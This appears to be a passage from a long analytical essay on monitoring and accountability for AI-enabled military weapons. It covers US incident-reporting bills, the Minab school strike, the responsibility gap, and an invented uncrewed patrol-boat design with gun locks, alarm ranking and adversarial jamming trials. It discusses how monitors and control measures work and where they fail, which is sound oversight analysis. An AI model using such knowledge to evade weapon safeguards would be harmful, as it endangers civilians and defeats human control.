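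More reports can also make the next year safer. Near misses are usually far more common than accidents, so a fault tends to show itself several times before it kills anyone. If a fault causes 30 near misses for each accident and crews report 5% of them at random, the chance of at least one report before the accident is:

1 − 0.95³⁰ ≈ 79%

At 1% the chance would be only 26%, and at 20% it would be close to 100%. But one report among thousands is easy to overlook, and somebody is more likely to recognise the pattern after a second or third.

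A rise in reports is therefore good news only if incidents haven't also risen, which the reports alone can't show. NASA warns against using its voluntary reports to estimate how often something happens. To find out whether incidents have risen, a force would need an independent audit like the one in the worked example.

Military drones also differ from airliners in ways that make aviation's confidential incident reporting harder to copy. A pilot who reports a confusing approach may be protecting her own life, since she will fly it again. A drone operator is usually far from the people a faulty weapon endangers, and those people have no form for reporting problems. A near miss with a weapon might also be evidence of a crime, which an airline's near miss rarely is. American forces already have a duty to report suspected violations of the law of war, and a confidential channel must not let them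 avoid it.

### The incident-reporting proposals of 2026

Three proposals in Congress would have created something similar for military AI. It is unclear whether the final defence bill kept any of them, but they show what legislators think a force should report.

| | Kelly's bill | House programme | S. 4656 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main reportable events | Weapon malfunctions, unintended behaviour, wrongly selected targets, failures between operator and machine | AI that causes or could foreseeably cause unintended harm, leaves its approved limits or performs materially worse | Security failures and worrying behaviour in large AI models |
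| Who reports | The defense secretary would decide | Unclear; troops, civilian staff and contractors could make protected reports | Companies that supply the models |
| Deadline | None | Unclear | 72 hours or 7 days |
| What Congress hears | A classified briefing at least every six months | Unclear | A notice within 7 days |

Kelly's bill comes closest to the incident reporting that autonomous military systems need. It would create a central repository modelled, as far as practicable, on aviation safety reporting. Its most valuable provision would require a report whenever a system selected a target against the commander's intent or the rules of engagement, whether or not it fired. If the harbour gun marked a ferry as hostile and the supervisor stopped the gun in time, the crew would still have to report the incident. The effectiveness metrics described earlier would probably omit it or count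 it as a success for the supervisor.

The repository departs from the aviation model because the defense secretary, who is at the top of every reporter's chain of command, would run it. Pilots distrusted the FAA for much the same reason, so NASA took over. The bill includes a channel for operators to raise concerns about a weapon's reliability or controls "without fear of reprisal", but an office outside the chain of command would probably receive franker reports.

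The House programme has broader definitions. In its alert *New AI Incident Reporting Program Proposed for DOD* (2026), the law firm Wiley Rein points out that no federal programme comprehensively tracks AI incidents, which suggests that the toolkit's repository has not filled the role. Under the draft, a good-faith report would not, "on the basis of that report alone", lead to adverse action on a contract. Wiley Rein thinks this may protect contractors less than they hope. A department that wanted to punish a company could look for a second reason. The firm also worries that contractors will hesitate to share unfinished models if they must report their weaknesses. That is a real drawback, but a buyer who never hears about a weakness is also worse off.

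S. 4656, Senator Kirsten Gillibrand's *Secure and Accountable Military AI Act of 2026*, is the only one of the three with firm deadlines. If a supplier discovers that someone has stolen its model or poisoned its training data, it has 72 hours to tell the Pentagon, which then has seven days to tell Congress. The supplier has seven days to report a newly found vulnerability, or deceptive or unauthorised behaviour by the model. Congress would therefore hear within 10 days of the discovery in the first case and 14 days in the second.

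Yet these deadlines mostly concern the security of the model. If targeting software recommended a school as a target because its map was out of date, there would be no theft or sabotage to report, and the model might have worked as designed. The defense secretary could add such cases to the list but would not be required to.

The bill is stronger on the first metric. Each high-consequence use of AI, including software that recommends targets, would need an identified decision-maker or chain of decision-makers with the "authority and practical ability" to pause or override the system. Under this wording, a navy could not name the harbour gun's supervisor, who has the authority but not the practical ability. Congress would normally receive the names 15 days before the first deployment of each new category.

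### The school at Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the war in Iran, a strike hit an elementary school in the town of Minab. It is the most serious recent case in which AI-assisted targeting is at issue, and it tests nearly every metric in the table.

The Pentagon has not published an investigation, but a fact-finding mission for the UN Human Rights Council has. It reported on 17 September that it had "reasonable grounds" to believe the United States had committed war crimes in two strikes, including the one at Minab, according to The Korea Times' *UN-backed experts cite possible US war crimes in Iran strikes* (2026). The mission counted 157 deaths at Minab. It is unclear how far it examined the targeting software, and it would have needed American logs to do that well.

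The Pentagon had not published its own inquiry by 23 October, when EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026) described AI's role as unresolved. The inquiry's known findings come from officials who spoke to reporters. The Chinese news site ifeng (2026), relaying American coverage, says investigators blamed poor intelligence, outdated images and too much reliance on AI. The target had once been a military site, but commercial satellite pictures from 2018 show brightly coloured walls and a football pitch. An American analyst noticed the change in 2019 and recorded it in a system that wasn't connected to the main military database.

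Some staff at Central Command, which ran the war, had expected the Maven software to flag outdated or inconsistent information about targets. Palantir, which makes Maven, said it was not responsible for the underlying data or for spotting gaps in intelligence. If both accounts are right, the staff relied on a check that Palantir didn't think it was providing.

Others reject the emphasis on AI. Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* cites sources who blame human error, and notes that reviewers with old information had little reason to doubt that the area was military. *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026) names only AI in its headline, but its text also lists staff cuts and old imagery. The dispute is partly about words, since a person may well have approved the strike, as the retired general David Petraeus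 believes, and Maven may also have recommended the site, as Bloomberg reported. In either case, acting on the analyst's note would have prevented the error.

That note is the strongest argument for the last metric in the table. Somebody recorded the fault about seven years before the strike, but no one tracked whether the correction had reached the database that targeters used. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* mentions a proposal for software that checks targets against public maps and sends anomalies to a person. Such software would be cheap and might have flagged the school, but it wouldn't flag a clinic that is missing from public maps.

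The case also shows that "time to finding" needs a careful definition.

| Event | Days after the strike |
|---|---|
| Evidence of an American mistake based on old intelligence begins to emerge | About 7 |
| Investigators submit findings to Central Command | 32 to 61 |
| Central Command's chief tells Congress the inquiry is "coming to an end" | 80 |
| Lawmakers demand the findings | 135 |
| UN mission publishes its report | 201 |
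| Pentagon's report still unpublished | 237 |

The first two dates come from a CNN report carried by KEYT, the third from Bloomberg Government's *Iranian Girls School Investigation Near End, Centcom Chief Says* (2026), and the fourth from Stewart and Ali's *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike* (2026). The Pentagon could claim a time to finding of two months at most, which is quick for such a complicated case, but the public was still waiting for the findings after nearly eight months. An official told CNN that the delay came from the need to look further, because the failures went back years. Common Dreams' *Pentagon Plans to Withhold Report on US Massacre of Iranian Kids* (2026) reported in October that the department planned to hold the report until after the November elections, and both explanations could be true. By comparison, in 1988 the Pentagon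 released its investigation of the Vincennes shootdown after about seven weeks.

A force should therefore record two times, one to a signed finding and one to publication.

### Paperwork and the responsibility gap

All six metrics could reach 100% without anyone being held accountable for a death. The navy could name the officer, keep a perfect log, report and investigate the incident promptly, update the software and close the file. Critics of accountability metrics think this is the likely outcome, because a force will improve whatever is easy to count, such as completed forms.

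Philosophers call a deeper version of this worry the responsibility gap. Robert Sparrow made the best-known case for it in 2007. If an autonomous weapon kills the wrong people, its programmers can say they warned that it might make mistakes, and its commander can say she could not have predicted this particular choice. Punishing the machine would be pointless. So there may be nobody it would be fair to blame, however good the records are.

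The usual reply is that the commander is responsible, and there are two versions of it. The narrower one is command responsibility, a doctrine of criminal law. Under the treaty that set up the International Criminal Court, a commander is liable for crimes by forces under her effective control if three things are true:

1. She knew, or should have known in the circumstances, that they were committing crimes or were about to.
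2. She failed to take all necessary and reasonable measures to prevent the crimes or to have them investigated.
3. The crimes resulted from her failure to control her forces properly.

The United States hasn't joined the International Criminal Court but accepts a version of the doctrine of command responsibility. The doctrine fits autonomous weapons badly because it applies only when somebody has committed a crime. A gun can't commit a crime, and if it misreads a radar echo, its crew may not have committed one either. Crootof (2026), in *Blame the Pentagon, Not AI, for Preventable Targeting Mistakes*, thinks only people who act wilfully should be criminally liable for war crimes, but calls the result a loophole for accidents.

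Accountability works better when it isn't limited to war crimes. A commander chooses the weapon, the place and the settings, and she can be held responsible for those choices even if she could not predict each shot, much as the owner of a dangerous dog can be. Her superiors can reprimand her, remove her from command or have her tried for neglecting her duty, even if no war crime occurred. The US military disciplined 16 of its members after an American aircraft attacked a hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan, in 2015 and killed at least 42 people, though it charged none of them with a crime. It disciplined nobody for a 2021 drone strike in Kabul that killed ten civilians.

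Autonomous weapons caused neither of those tragedies, so much of the gap is older than the technology and depends on what a force is willing to do. Crootof similarly blames what happened at Minab on a careless process for choosing targets, and says the Pentagon had scrapped the policies and posts it created after 2022 to reduce civilian harm. Kelly's bill would set up an office for that purpose by law and have it coordinate investigations.

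The metrics still matter because they supply the evidence that both versions need. Suppose a crew reports on Monday that the harbour gun keeps marking small civilian craft as hostile. The report reaches the commander on Tuesday, she leaves automatic mode on, and on Friday the gun kills a fisherman. Because the dated report is on file, she can't say she didn't know about the problem, which might have been true if no one had reported it.

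This gives a commander a reason to prefer ignorance, and the words "should have known" only partly remedy that. The audit helps here too, because a commander who has read that her crews report about half of their incidents can't treat a month with few reports as proof that the gun works.

It also eases the conflict between assigning blame and encouraging frank reporting. Aviation reporting systems encourage people to report mistakes by protecting those who do. A military system could likewise protect a crew that reports an honest mistake, without having to protect a commander who reads the report and does nothing.

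A seventh metric would address the critics more directly by measuring the share of findings after which a senior officer recorded a decision about the people involved. A decision to take no action would count if the officer gave reasons. Counting punishments would be worse, because a force could raise that number by disciplining junior operators, who may have had only a red symbol on a screen and two seconds to decide, while overlooking whoever approved the arrangement.

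Crootof would add compensation for harmed civilians, which doesn't require proof of a crime. A force could measure the time from a strike to an acknowledgement and an offer of payment. On 20 September, 204 days after the strike on Minab, ifeng reported that the United States had not publicly accepted responsibility for it.

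## Designing monitoring for operational use

A navy has to decide on its checks, records and supervisors before a mission starts. In an invented example, six uncrewed boats patrol a naval anchorage beside a busy civilian port. Each has radar, cameras and a machine gun for stopping uncrewed boats full of explosives. Two supervisors ashore each watch three boats over radio links that can fail for 20 minutes at a time. A crewed gun on the shore also covers the anchorage.

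An attacker approaches at 20 m/s. The recognition model usually flags it 1,200 m before the last point at which a boat's gun could stop it, which gives 60 s. The alert takes 2 s to reach a supervisor, her approval takes 2 s to travel back, and the gun needs 10 s to aim:

60 − (2 + 2 + 10) = 46 s

The operator takes 20 s on average to decide, which is fast enough for the navy to require her approval for every shot. The boats steer themselves, but this requirement makes their guns semi-autonomous weapons. A battery facing missiles would rarely have time for such approval.

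### Starting from the failures

The two worst failures are firing on a civilian or friendly craft and failing to stop a real attacker. Making the gun quicker to fire reduces missed attackers but increases mistaken shots, so the design needs a separate check for each failure. The other failures matter mainly because they can lead to one of these two.

| Failure | Signal | Check | Where it runs | Who is told | Time allowed | Action |
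|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gun aims at the wrong craft | Picture, speed and heading | Supervisor judges the picture; gun controller looks for her signed approval | Ashore and on board | That boat's supervisor | 46 s | No approval, no shot |
| Model misses an attacker | Radar track | Any fast craft heading for the anchorage, whatever its label | On board | Supervisor and shore gun crew | 46 s | Supervisor approves a shot, or the shore gun fires |
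| Link fails | Signed reply from shore every second | Three replies missing in a row | On board and ashore | Supervisor | 3 s | Lock the gun |
| Position is false | Satellite position; radar range and bearing to a lighthouse | The two differ by over 100 m | On board | Supervisor | 5 s | Lock the gun; steer by radar |
| Boat is about to leave its area | Position and speed | Predicted path crosses the boundary within 30 s | On board | Supervisor | 30 s | Backup controller turns the boat |
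| Intruder controls the boat's computers | Messages on the internal wiring | Unknown sender or command | On board | Supervisor and cybersecurity team | 1 s | Cut power to the gun |
| Supervisor is overloaded | Time since an urgent alarm appeared | No response after 10 s | Ashore | The other supervisor, then the watch officer | 10 s | Pass on the alarm |
| Model gets worse | Share of craft without a label; checked sample of pictures | Cumulative-sum test | Ashore | Squadron commander and engineers | 1 day | Tighten the limits and investigate |
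| Recorder fails | Recorder's own status | Missing entry or full memory | On board | Supervisor and maintenance crew | 1 min | Send shot records ashore live; replace the recorder |

A check has to run on board if the link to shore might fail before the check finishes. Checks that need human judgement or compare several boats should run ashore. The boat and the shore both check the link because jamming can block signals in one direction but not the other. A boat therefore treats its link as working only when it receives a fresh, signed reply from the shore.

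The check for missed attackers does not use the model's label, because the radar will show something fast heading for the ships even if the model has missed it. This check will also flag speedboats, so it alerts people and never unlocks a gun.

Locking the gun after three missing replies is a compromise. If the radio loses 1% of replies at random, a gun on one of the six boats will lock needlessly about once every two days. At 5%, this will happen about 60 times a day across the six boats, mostly for a few seconds each time. The navy could wait for more missing replies, but the gun would then stay unlocked for longer with nobody able to stop it.

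### What the section 228 demonstration monitors

The check for intruders resembles monitoring that Congress has already ordered. Section 228 of the US defence act for fiscal year 2026 requires the Pentagon to demonstrate near real-time monitoring on selected weapon platforms. The act became law on 18 December 2025, according to the White House's *Congressional Bill S. 1071 Signed into Law* (2025).

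Despite its name, the demonstration is mainly about the condition and security of the machine. The House Armed Services Committee's *Innovation and Technology Legislative Summary* lists its purposes as cybersecurity and maintenance. The House's earlier version of the provision, reproduced on the legislation website Bill Sponsor, called for equipment that monitors radio signals and the serial bus, the internal wiring over which a weapon's computers exchange messages. That version gave priority to MH-60R helicopters and MQ-9 drones, and the demonstration would have measured results such as how well the equipment detected cyber threats and predicted maintenance problems. The final law may differ in these details.

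On a patrol boat, a monitor of this kind could detect an unfamiliar device sending commands to the gun, or a failing part sending garbled data. It wouldn't detect that the recognition model had mislabelled a fishing boat as an attacker, because "hostile, bearing 040" is a normal message.

The House Armed Services Committee's June 2026 version of the next defence bill would add at least three platforms to the demonstration. The Pentagon would have two years from the original act to choose them. If it used all that time, the last ones would join in December 2027, about nine months before the programme's authority ran out. That is long enough to find out whether the equipment works on a new platform, but it leaves little time to observe rare intrusions.

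### Limits fixed before launch

The squadron commander sets some limits before the boats leave, while there is time to consult a lawyer and a chart. These limits cover the patrol area, the mission hours, the directions in which each gun must never point, and the number of bursts it may fire. Each gun may fire only at craft moving towards the anchorage faster than 15 m/s, so it cannot fire at a fishing boat moving at 4 m/s even if the model mislabels the boat and a tired supervisor approves the shot.

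These limits also exclude some real threats, such as an attack boat that drifts in slowly among the fishing fleet. The commander should tell the shore gun crew that they have to deal with those.

During the mission, either supervisor can tighten a limit alone, but loosening one requires approval from both supervisors and the watch officer, because loosening a limit by mistake in a hurry can kill somebody. The boat's software should reject any change without the required signatures.

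Each approval to fire also needs a signature, so that an inquiry can identify who gave it. The House Armed Services Committee's June bill includes a related pilot programme, which would let the Pentagon test commercial technology that ties a consequential action to the person who authorised it, with a report due by March 2028. The programme aims to improve cybersecurity and physical security, but the technology could also help investigate a wrongful shot.

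### When the link fails

A boat without a link can hold its position, return to base or continue its patrol with its gun locked. The commander chooses one of these actions for each task before launch.

Holding position suits a boat that guards a fixed point inside the anchorage, because its radar keeps recording, other vessels know where to expect it, and it stays within sight of people. Holding position would be a poor choice outside the harbour, where an enemy could board a stationary boat.

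A boat that loses its link beside a shipping lane should return, because it has to avoid large ships without help and a collision could kill people. Its stored route should stay clear of the lane and rely on radar landmarks, since an enemy who jams the link may also falsify the satellite position. But if all six boats went home whenever they lost their links, an enemy could use a jammer to clear them from the approaches.

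Continuing to patrol with the gun locked makes sense for boats watching open water. At 10 m/s, a boat can cover 12 km in 20 minutes and bring back radar tracks that nobody would otherwise have. It has to avoid other craft by itself, so the navy should let it continue only where it has passed tests in similar traffic.

The House Armed Services Committee's June bill would have given the Navy 180 days to ensure that its uncrewed boats, including those already in use, could operate autonomously when communications or satellite navigation failed. The Navy would then have had to brief Congress on the boats' ability to carry out preauthorized tasks, obey safety constraints, and change or end a mission within preset limits. The list is sensible, but the bill doesn't specify whether a boat may fire without a communications link, and a "preauthorized" task could include an attack.

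### Authority that narrows as information ages

During a link failure, a supervisor's information goes out of date even though the boat's own sensors keep updating. A boat moving at 20 m/s could be 60 m from its last reported position after 3 s, 2.4 km away after 2 minutes and 24 km away after 20 minutes. A supervisor who approves firing based on old information knows little about who is now in front of the gun.

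| Time since the last signed reply | What the boat may do |
|---|---|
| Under 3 s | Patrol, track other craft and fire at one that a supervisor has approved |
| 3 s to 2 min | Patrol and track; the gun locks, but unlocks when the link returns |
| 2 to 25 min | Follow its lost-link plan; the gun stays locked until a supervisor has reviewed the boat |
| Over 25 min | Return to base with the gun locked |

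The last limit is 25 minutes because the navy expects communication failures of up to 20 minutes. A longer silence suggests damage or capture rather than ordinary jamming.

Each approval also expires after 15 s, just long enough for the gun to aim and fire, and covers only one radar track. If the track disappears behind a ferry, the approval lapses at once, since the craft that emerges may be a different one.

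The defence is vulnerable when the link returns, because supervisors need time to review each boat. If all six boats reconnect together after 20 minutes and each review takes 30 s, two supervisors need 90 s to clear them all. An attacker can cover 1,800 m in that time. The supervisors should start with the boats facing the open sea, and the shore gun crew should stay ready until the reviews are finished.

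### Ranking alarms

The display ranks alarms by how soon somebody must act. A possible attacker ranks first, a boat near its boundary ranks lower, and a slow decline in the model's performance can wait for the morning meeting. The model's confidence shouldn't affect the order, because an uncertain detection may need more human attention than a clear one.

Suppose a supervisor gets two alarms at once, with 45 s left to decide on one craft and 30 s on the other. Each decision takes 20 s. If she handles the more urgent alarm first, she finishes the two decisions after 20 s and 40 s, both in time. If she handles the urgent alarm second, she finishes it 10 s late.

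Even when she handles alarms in the right order, she has little time to spare. If two arrive together, each with the usual 46 s limit, she finishes the second after 40 s on average. With a standard deviation of 5 s per decision, about one in five of these second decisions will be late, and three simultaneous alarms are too many for one person. The software should therefore send the second alarm to the other supervisor whenever he is free.

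An unanswered alarm never causes the gun to fire. This protects civilians, but an enemy can overload the supervisors with cheap decoys and send a real attack boat behind the decoys. The shore gun crew's own radar display therefore shows every fast craft, so the crew doesn't have to wait for a supervisor to pass on an alarm.

Several alarms may also have a single cause. If a jammer cuts all six links, the supervisors should see one message that lists all six boats. If three boats detect the same craft, one alarm with the best of the three pictures is enough. But if the software wrongly merges two craft, it will hide one of them, so the alarm should show how many radar tracks it combines.

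### Trying to break the design

The testers should write down what they will measure and what counts as failure before they start. Otherwise they may be tempted to explain away a bad result. The House's version of the 2026 act, as posted on Bill Sponsor, would have required a plan naming the data and the methods of analysis before each military test event.

| Trial | What the testers do | Unacceptable result |
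|---|---|---|
| Jamming | Cut the link for 20 minutes at random moments, in one direction or both, including while the gun is aiming | A gun could fire more than 3 s after the last reply, or a boat leaves its area |
| False telemetry | Shift the satellite position slowly, replay old status messages, and use the key from a "captured" boat | A boat leaves its area before any alarm, or the key works for another boat |
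| Simultaneous alerts | Send four fast craft at once, some of them civilian | Supervisors approve a shot at a civilian craft, or miss the deadline for more than 5% of attackers |
| Tired crew | Repeat the alerts late in a night watch, in the second week of nights | The crew catches at least 5 percentage points fewer of the model's errors than a rested crew |

If all 60 runs at sea in the jamming trial are clean, the failure rate could still be as high as about 5%, which is far too high for the lock on a gun. Engineers can connect the real gun controller to a simulated radio and run 3,000 more cases on a bench. If those are also clean, the upper limit would fall to about 0.1%. The bench can't reproduce waves, salt or a badly fitted aerial, so the navy needs both kinds of test.

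Realistic jamming is also hard to arrange in peacetime because it can disrupt civilian receivers. A section on testing small drones in the House Armed Services Committee's June bill would require the Pentagon to identify legal and regulatory obstacles to jamming and falsifying satellite navigation signals in US airspace. A navy may face similar obstacles near a port.

In the false-telemetry trial, suppose the testers shift the boat's satellite position by 0.5 m every second. The lighthouse check allows a difference of 100 m, so the alarm sounds after 200 s. If the boat normally stays 300 m inside its boundary, it should still be about 200 m inside when the alarm sounds. A slower shift delays the alarm but doesn't take the boat further out, because the check compares the satellite position against a fixed landmark.

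The tired-crew trial uses recorded scenes with the guns disconnected. Suppose rested supervisors catch 190 of 200 errors (95%) and tired ones catch 176 (88%). A gap that large would rarely arise by chance, so the navy should shorten the watch and repeat the trial. Telling crews to concentrate harder would be easier but probably wouldn't help much.

A design can pass all four trials and still fail when the problems occur together, so the final exercise should combine them the way an enemy might. The testers jam all six boats during the night watch, restore the links, and attack while the supervisors are still reviewing the boats. If the boats and the shore gun together can't stop that attack in most runs, the navy should change the plan before it sends the boats out.

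### The systems-engineering criticism

Working from failures to checks and then to tests is ordinary systems engineering, which builders of aircraft and reactors have used for decades. In *Designing Lawful Military AI*, Assaad and Dorsey (2025) argue that armed forces are developing and fielding AI without this discipline. They blame pressure for speed and a habit, borrowed from commercial software, of releasing a product early and correcting it later. Correcting a military system after its release can't undo a strike it has already made on the wrong building.

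Some developers reply that traditional testing methods no longer suit systems as complex as modern AI. Assaad and Dorsey accept that testing has to change, but see no reason to abandon it. They propose building legal requirements into four stages of a system's life. Planners would identify legal duties at the start, designers would require systems that people can audit, developers would test against those duties, and operators would learn their legal responsibilities along with the controls. Governments would also refuse to buy a system until its supplier had demonstrated compliance.

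This criticism is fair for some military AI projects but not all. It rests largely on reports about Israeli targeting software in Gaza, and it gets some support from GAO's finding that four of ten Pentagon projects had no requirements matching the department's AI principles. The X-62A's learned pilot, however, was carefully engineered to fly inside a protection system that had been in use for decades.

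Assaad and Dorsey also concede that Lavender could in principle have passed a formal legal review, and that the problem was more how the army used it. Better engineering before deployment might not have prevented that use. They describe a similar shift with Maven, which began as a tool for analysing video and became a targeting tool after operators experimented with it. The patrol boats' role could change in the same way if a new commander sent them to stop smugglers. Most smugglers' boats are fast and carry people, so the speed limit that protects fishing boats would not protect the people on board. The patrol boats' software should accept only tasks that the navy has reviewed.

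### Learning between patrols

Some faults will appear only in service, however good the trials are. *Iterative Assessment for Military Artificial Intelligence (AI) Systems* (Kwik, 2025) proposes a way to stop them from causing repeated harm. Units would check what happened to civilians after each use and share reports with each other and with their superiors. Commanders would adjust their use of the system at once, and lawyers would revise its approval later.

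Kwik illustrates this with an invented case. Over a month, drones kill several civilians because a local clothing pattern, seen from a certain angle, makes the recognition model fail. Testers had checked local clothing, but not from that angle. Several platoons see the error, and each takes it for an isolated accident.

Many rules for reviewing a weapon again apply when the weapon or its surroundings change, so they wouldn't help here, where people have only learned something about the drones that was already true. The patrol-boat design can cover this case with a rule that reopens the boats' approval after two confirmed errors involving the same kind of craft anywhere in the navy.

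Squadrons can spot recurring errors much sooner if they share their error reports. Suppose ten squadrons use the same model, and each sees an average of 0.8 errors a month involving striped fishing boats. A single squadron has about a 19% chance of seeing two or more in a month. If the squadrons pool their reports, they can expect to see the third error after about 11 days.

Kwik describes three reasonable responses by a commander who learns of the pattern. She can stop using the drones, send extra surveillance and use them only where there are no local civilians, or keep them for defence in places without civilians. It would be unreasonable to check only for the distinctive clothing, because at that stage nobody has confirmed that the clothing is the cause. Similarly, after three errors with striped fishing boats, the commander should stop the guns from firing at any fishing boat until engineers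 find the cause. Restricting the guns to defence wouldn't help, since they are already defensive and the port is full of civilians.

The incident programme in the House Armed Services Committee's *H.R. 8800—National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* would have supported part of this. An official would have classified each incident as needing a local, programme-level or department-wide response. In department-wide cases, the system could not have continued in use until someone confirmed that any fixes in the plan were in place. This is stricter than Kwik's proposal, which leaves more to the commander's judgement.

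Kwik presents the framework as good practice rather than binding law, and acknowledges that armed forces rarely adopt it in full because it takes time, staff and networks. No trial has shown how much harm it prevents, but the Patriot failure at Dhahran supports it. The Army had data about the growing error two weeks before the strike, and could have ordered crews to restart the computer every few hours while they waited for new software.

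Kwik's proposal assumes that the force has already done all the usual testing and legal review, so it is compatible with the systems-engineering criticism. A force that skipped the tests and relied on reports from the field would find the system's faults by exposing civilians to them.

### What monitoring costs

Keeping two supervisors on duty day and night for six uncrewed boats takes 48 hours of work a day. If each person works eight hours a day, five days a week, the navy needs nine people. With one supervisor on duty per boat, it would need 26.

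Bandwidth is a smaller problem here. Status messages from six boats need about 10 kbit/s, while six video streams would need 24 Mbit/s (see the earlier figures). The design therefore sends a still picture with each alarm and keeps the video on board, so supervisors see less between alarms than they would like.

Asking a person also slows the response. The alert, decision and approval together take 24 s, during which an attacker travels 480 m. The navy can recover that time by placing the boats 480 m further out, if their radios still reach. For a missile flying at 300 m/s, the navy would have to detect it 7.2 km further out, which may be impossible.

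Deciding how much data to give the manufacturer is harder. Its engineers can't correct the model without pictures of the craft it got wrong. But full logs also reveal patrol routes, the places where links fail and the crews' reaction times. Anyone who stole them from the company's network would learn how to attack the port. The company would also have a conflict of interest if it decided which errors to examine.

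The navy could reasonably hold the logs and release selected cases, with positions and times removed, plus a random sample so that the company also sees errors nobody noticed. When a fault depends on the place or time, engineers can examine the full record on the navy's premises. The contract should let the navy read its own logs without the company's help. The House Armed Services Committee took a similar approach in the House draft's incident programme, which combined a way to share logs and model information quickly with procedures to protect sensitive material.

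### The commander's case for less monitoring

Some observers want navies to adopt uncrewed boats faster. After a US attack with such boats, the defence-acquisition newsletter *Headlines* urged the Navy to buy a wide range from several suppliers and let operational commands experiment with them. That would make monitoring more expensive, because each supplier may use its own log format. A commander could also fairly object that every check is one more thing that can break, and that an enemy will jam the links just before attacking, so the design would lock the guns when the ships most need them.

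Suppose 3,000 civilian craft pass within range of the guns each month and the links are down 5% of the time, so 150 pass during a failure. If the software would wrongly fire at 1 in 200 of them, guns left unlocked during these failures would fire at about nine civilian craft a year.

Suppose also that the enemy attacks twice a month, always during jamming. The shore gun alone stops 60% of the attackers. With their guns unlocked, the boats would stop 80% of the attackers they faced, raising the total to 92% and stopping about eight more attacks a year. The navy would therefore fire at roughly one civilian craft for each extra attack it stopped.

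That doesn't settle the matter, since one successful attack on a warship could kill more people than several wrongful shots. But a second crewed gun ashore could also stop more attacks, without unlocking the guns. If it worked as well as the first and independently of it, it would raise the share of attacks stopped from 60% to 84%, or about six more a year, with a person deciding on every shot.

The commander's case is much stronger if the port is closed to civilians. With three stray craft a month instead of 3,000, unlocked guns would fire at one about every 110 years on the same assumptions. She could reasonably ask for permission to leave them unlocked during a link failure, for a few hours and within a marked area. Somebody senior should sign that permission before launch. Leaving the guns unlocked would make them autonomous weapons, which need their own tests and review. The permission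 should end as soon as anyone reports civilians in the area, because residents may flee by sea in the fastest boats they can find if the town comes under attack.
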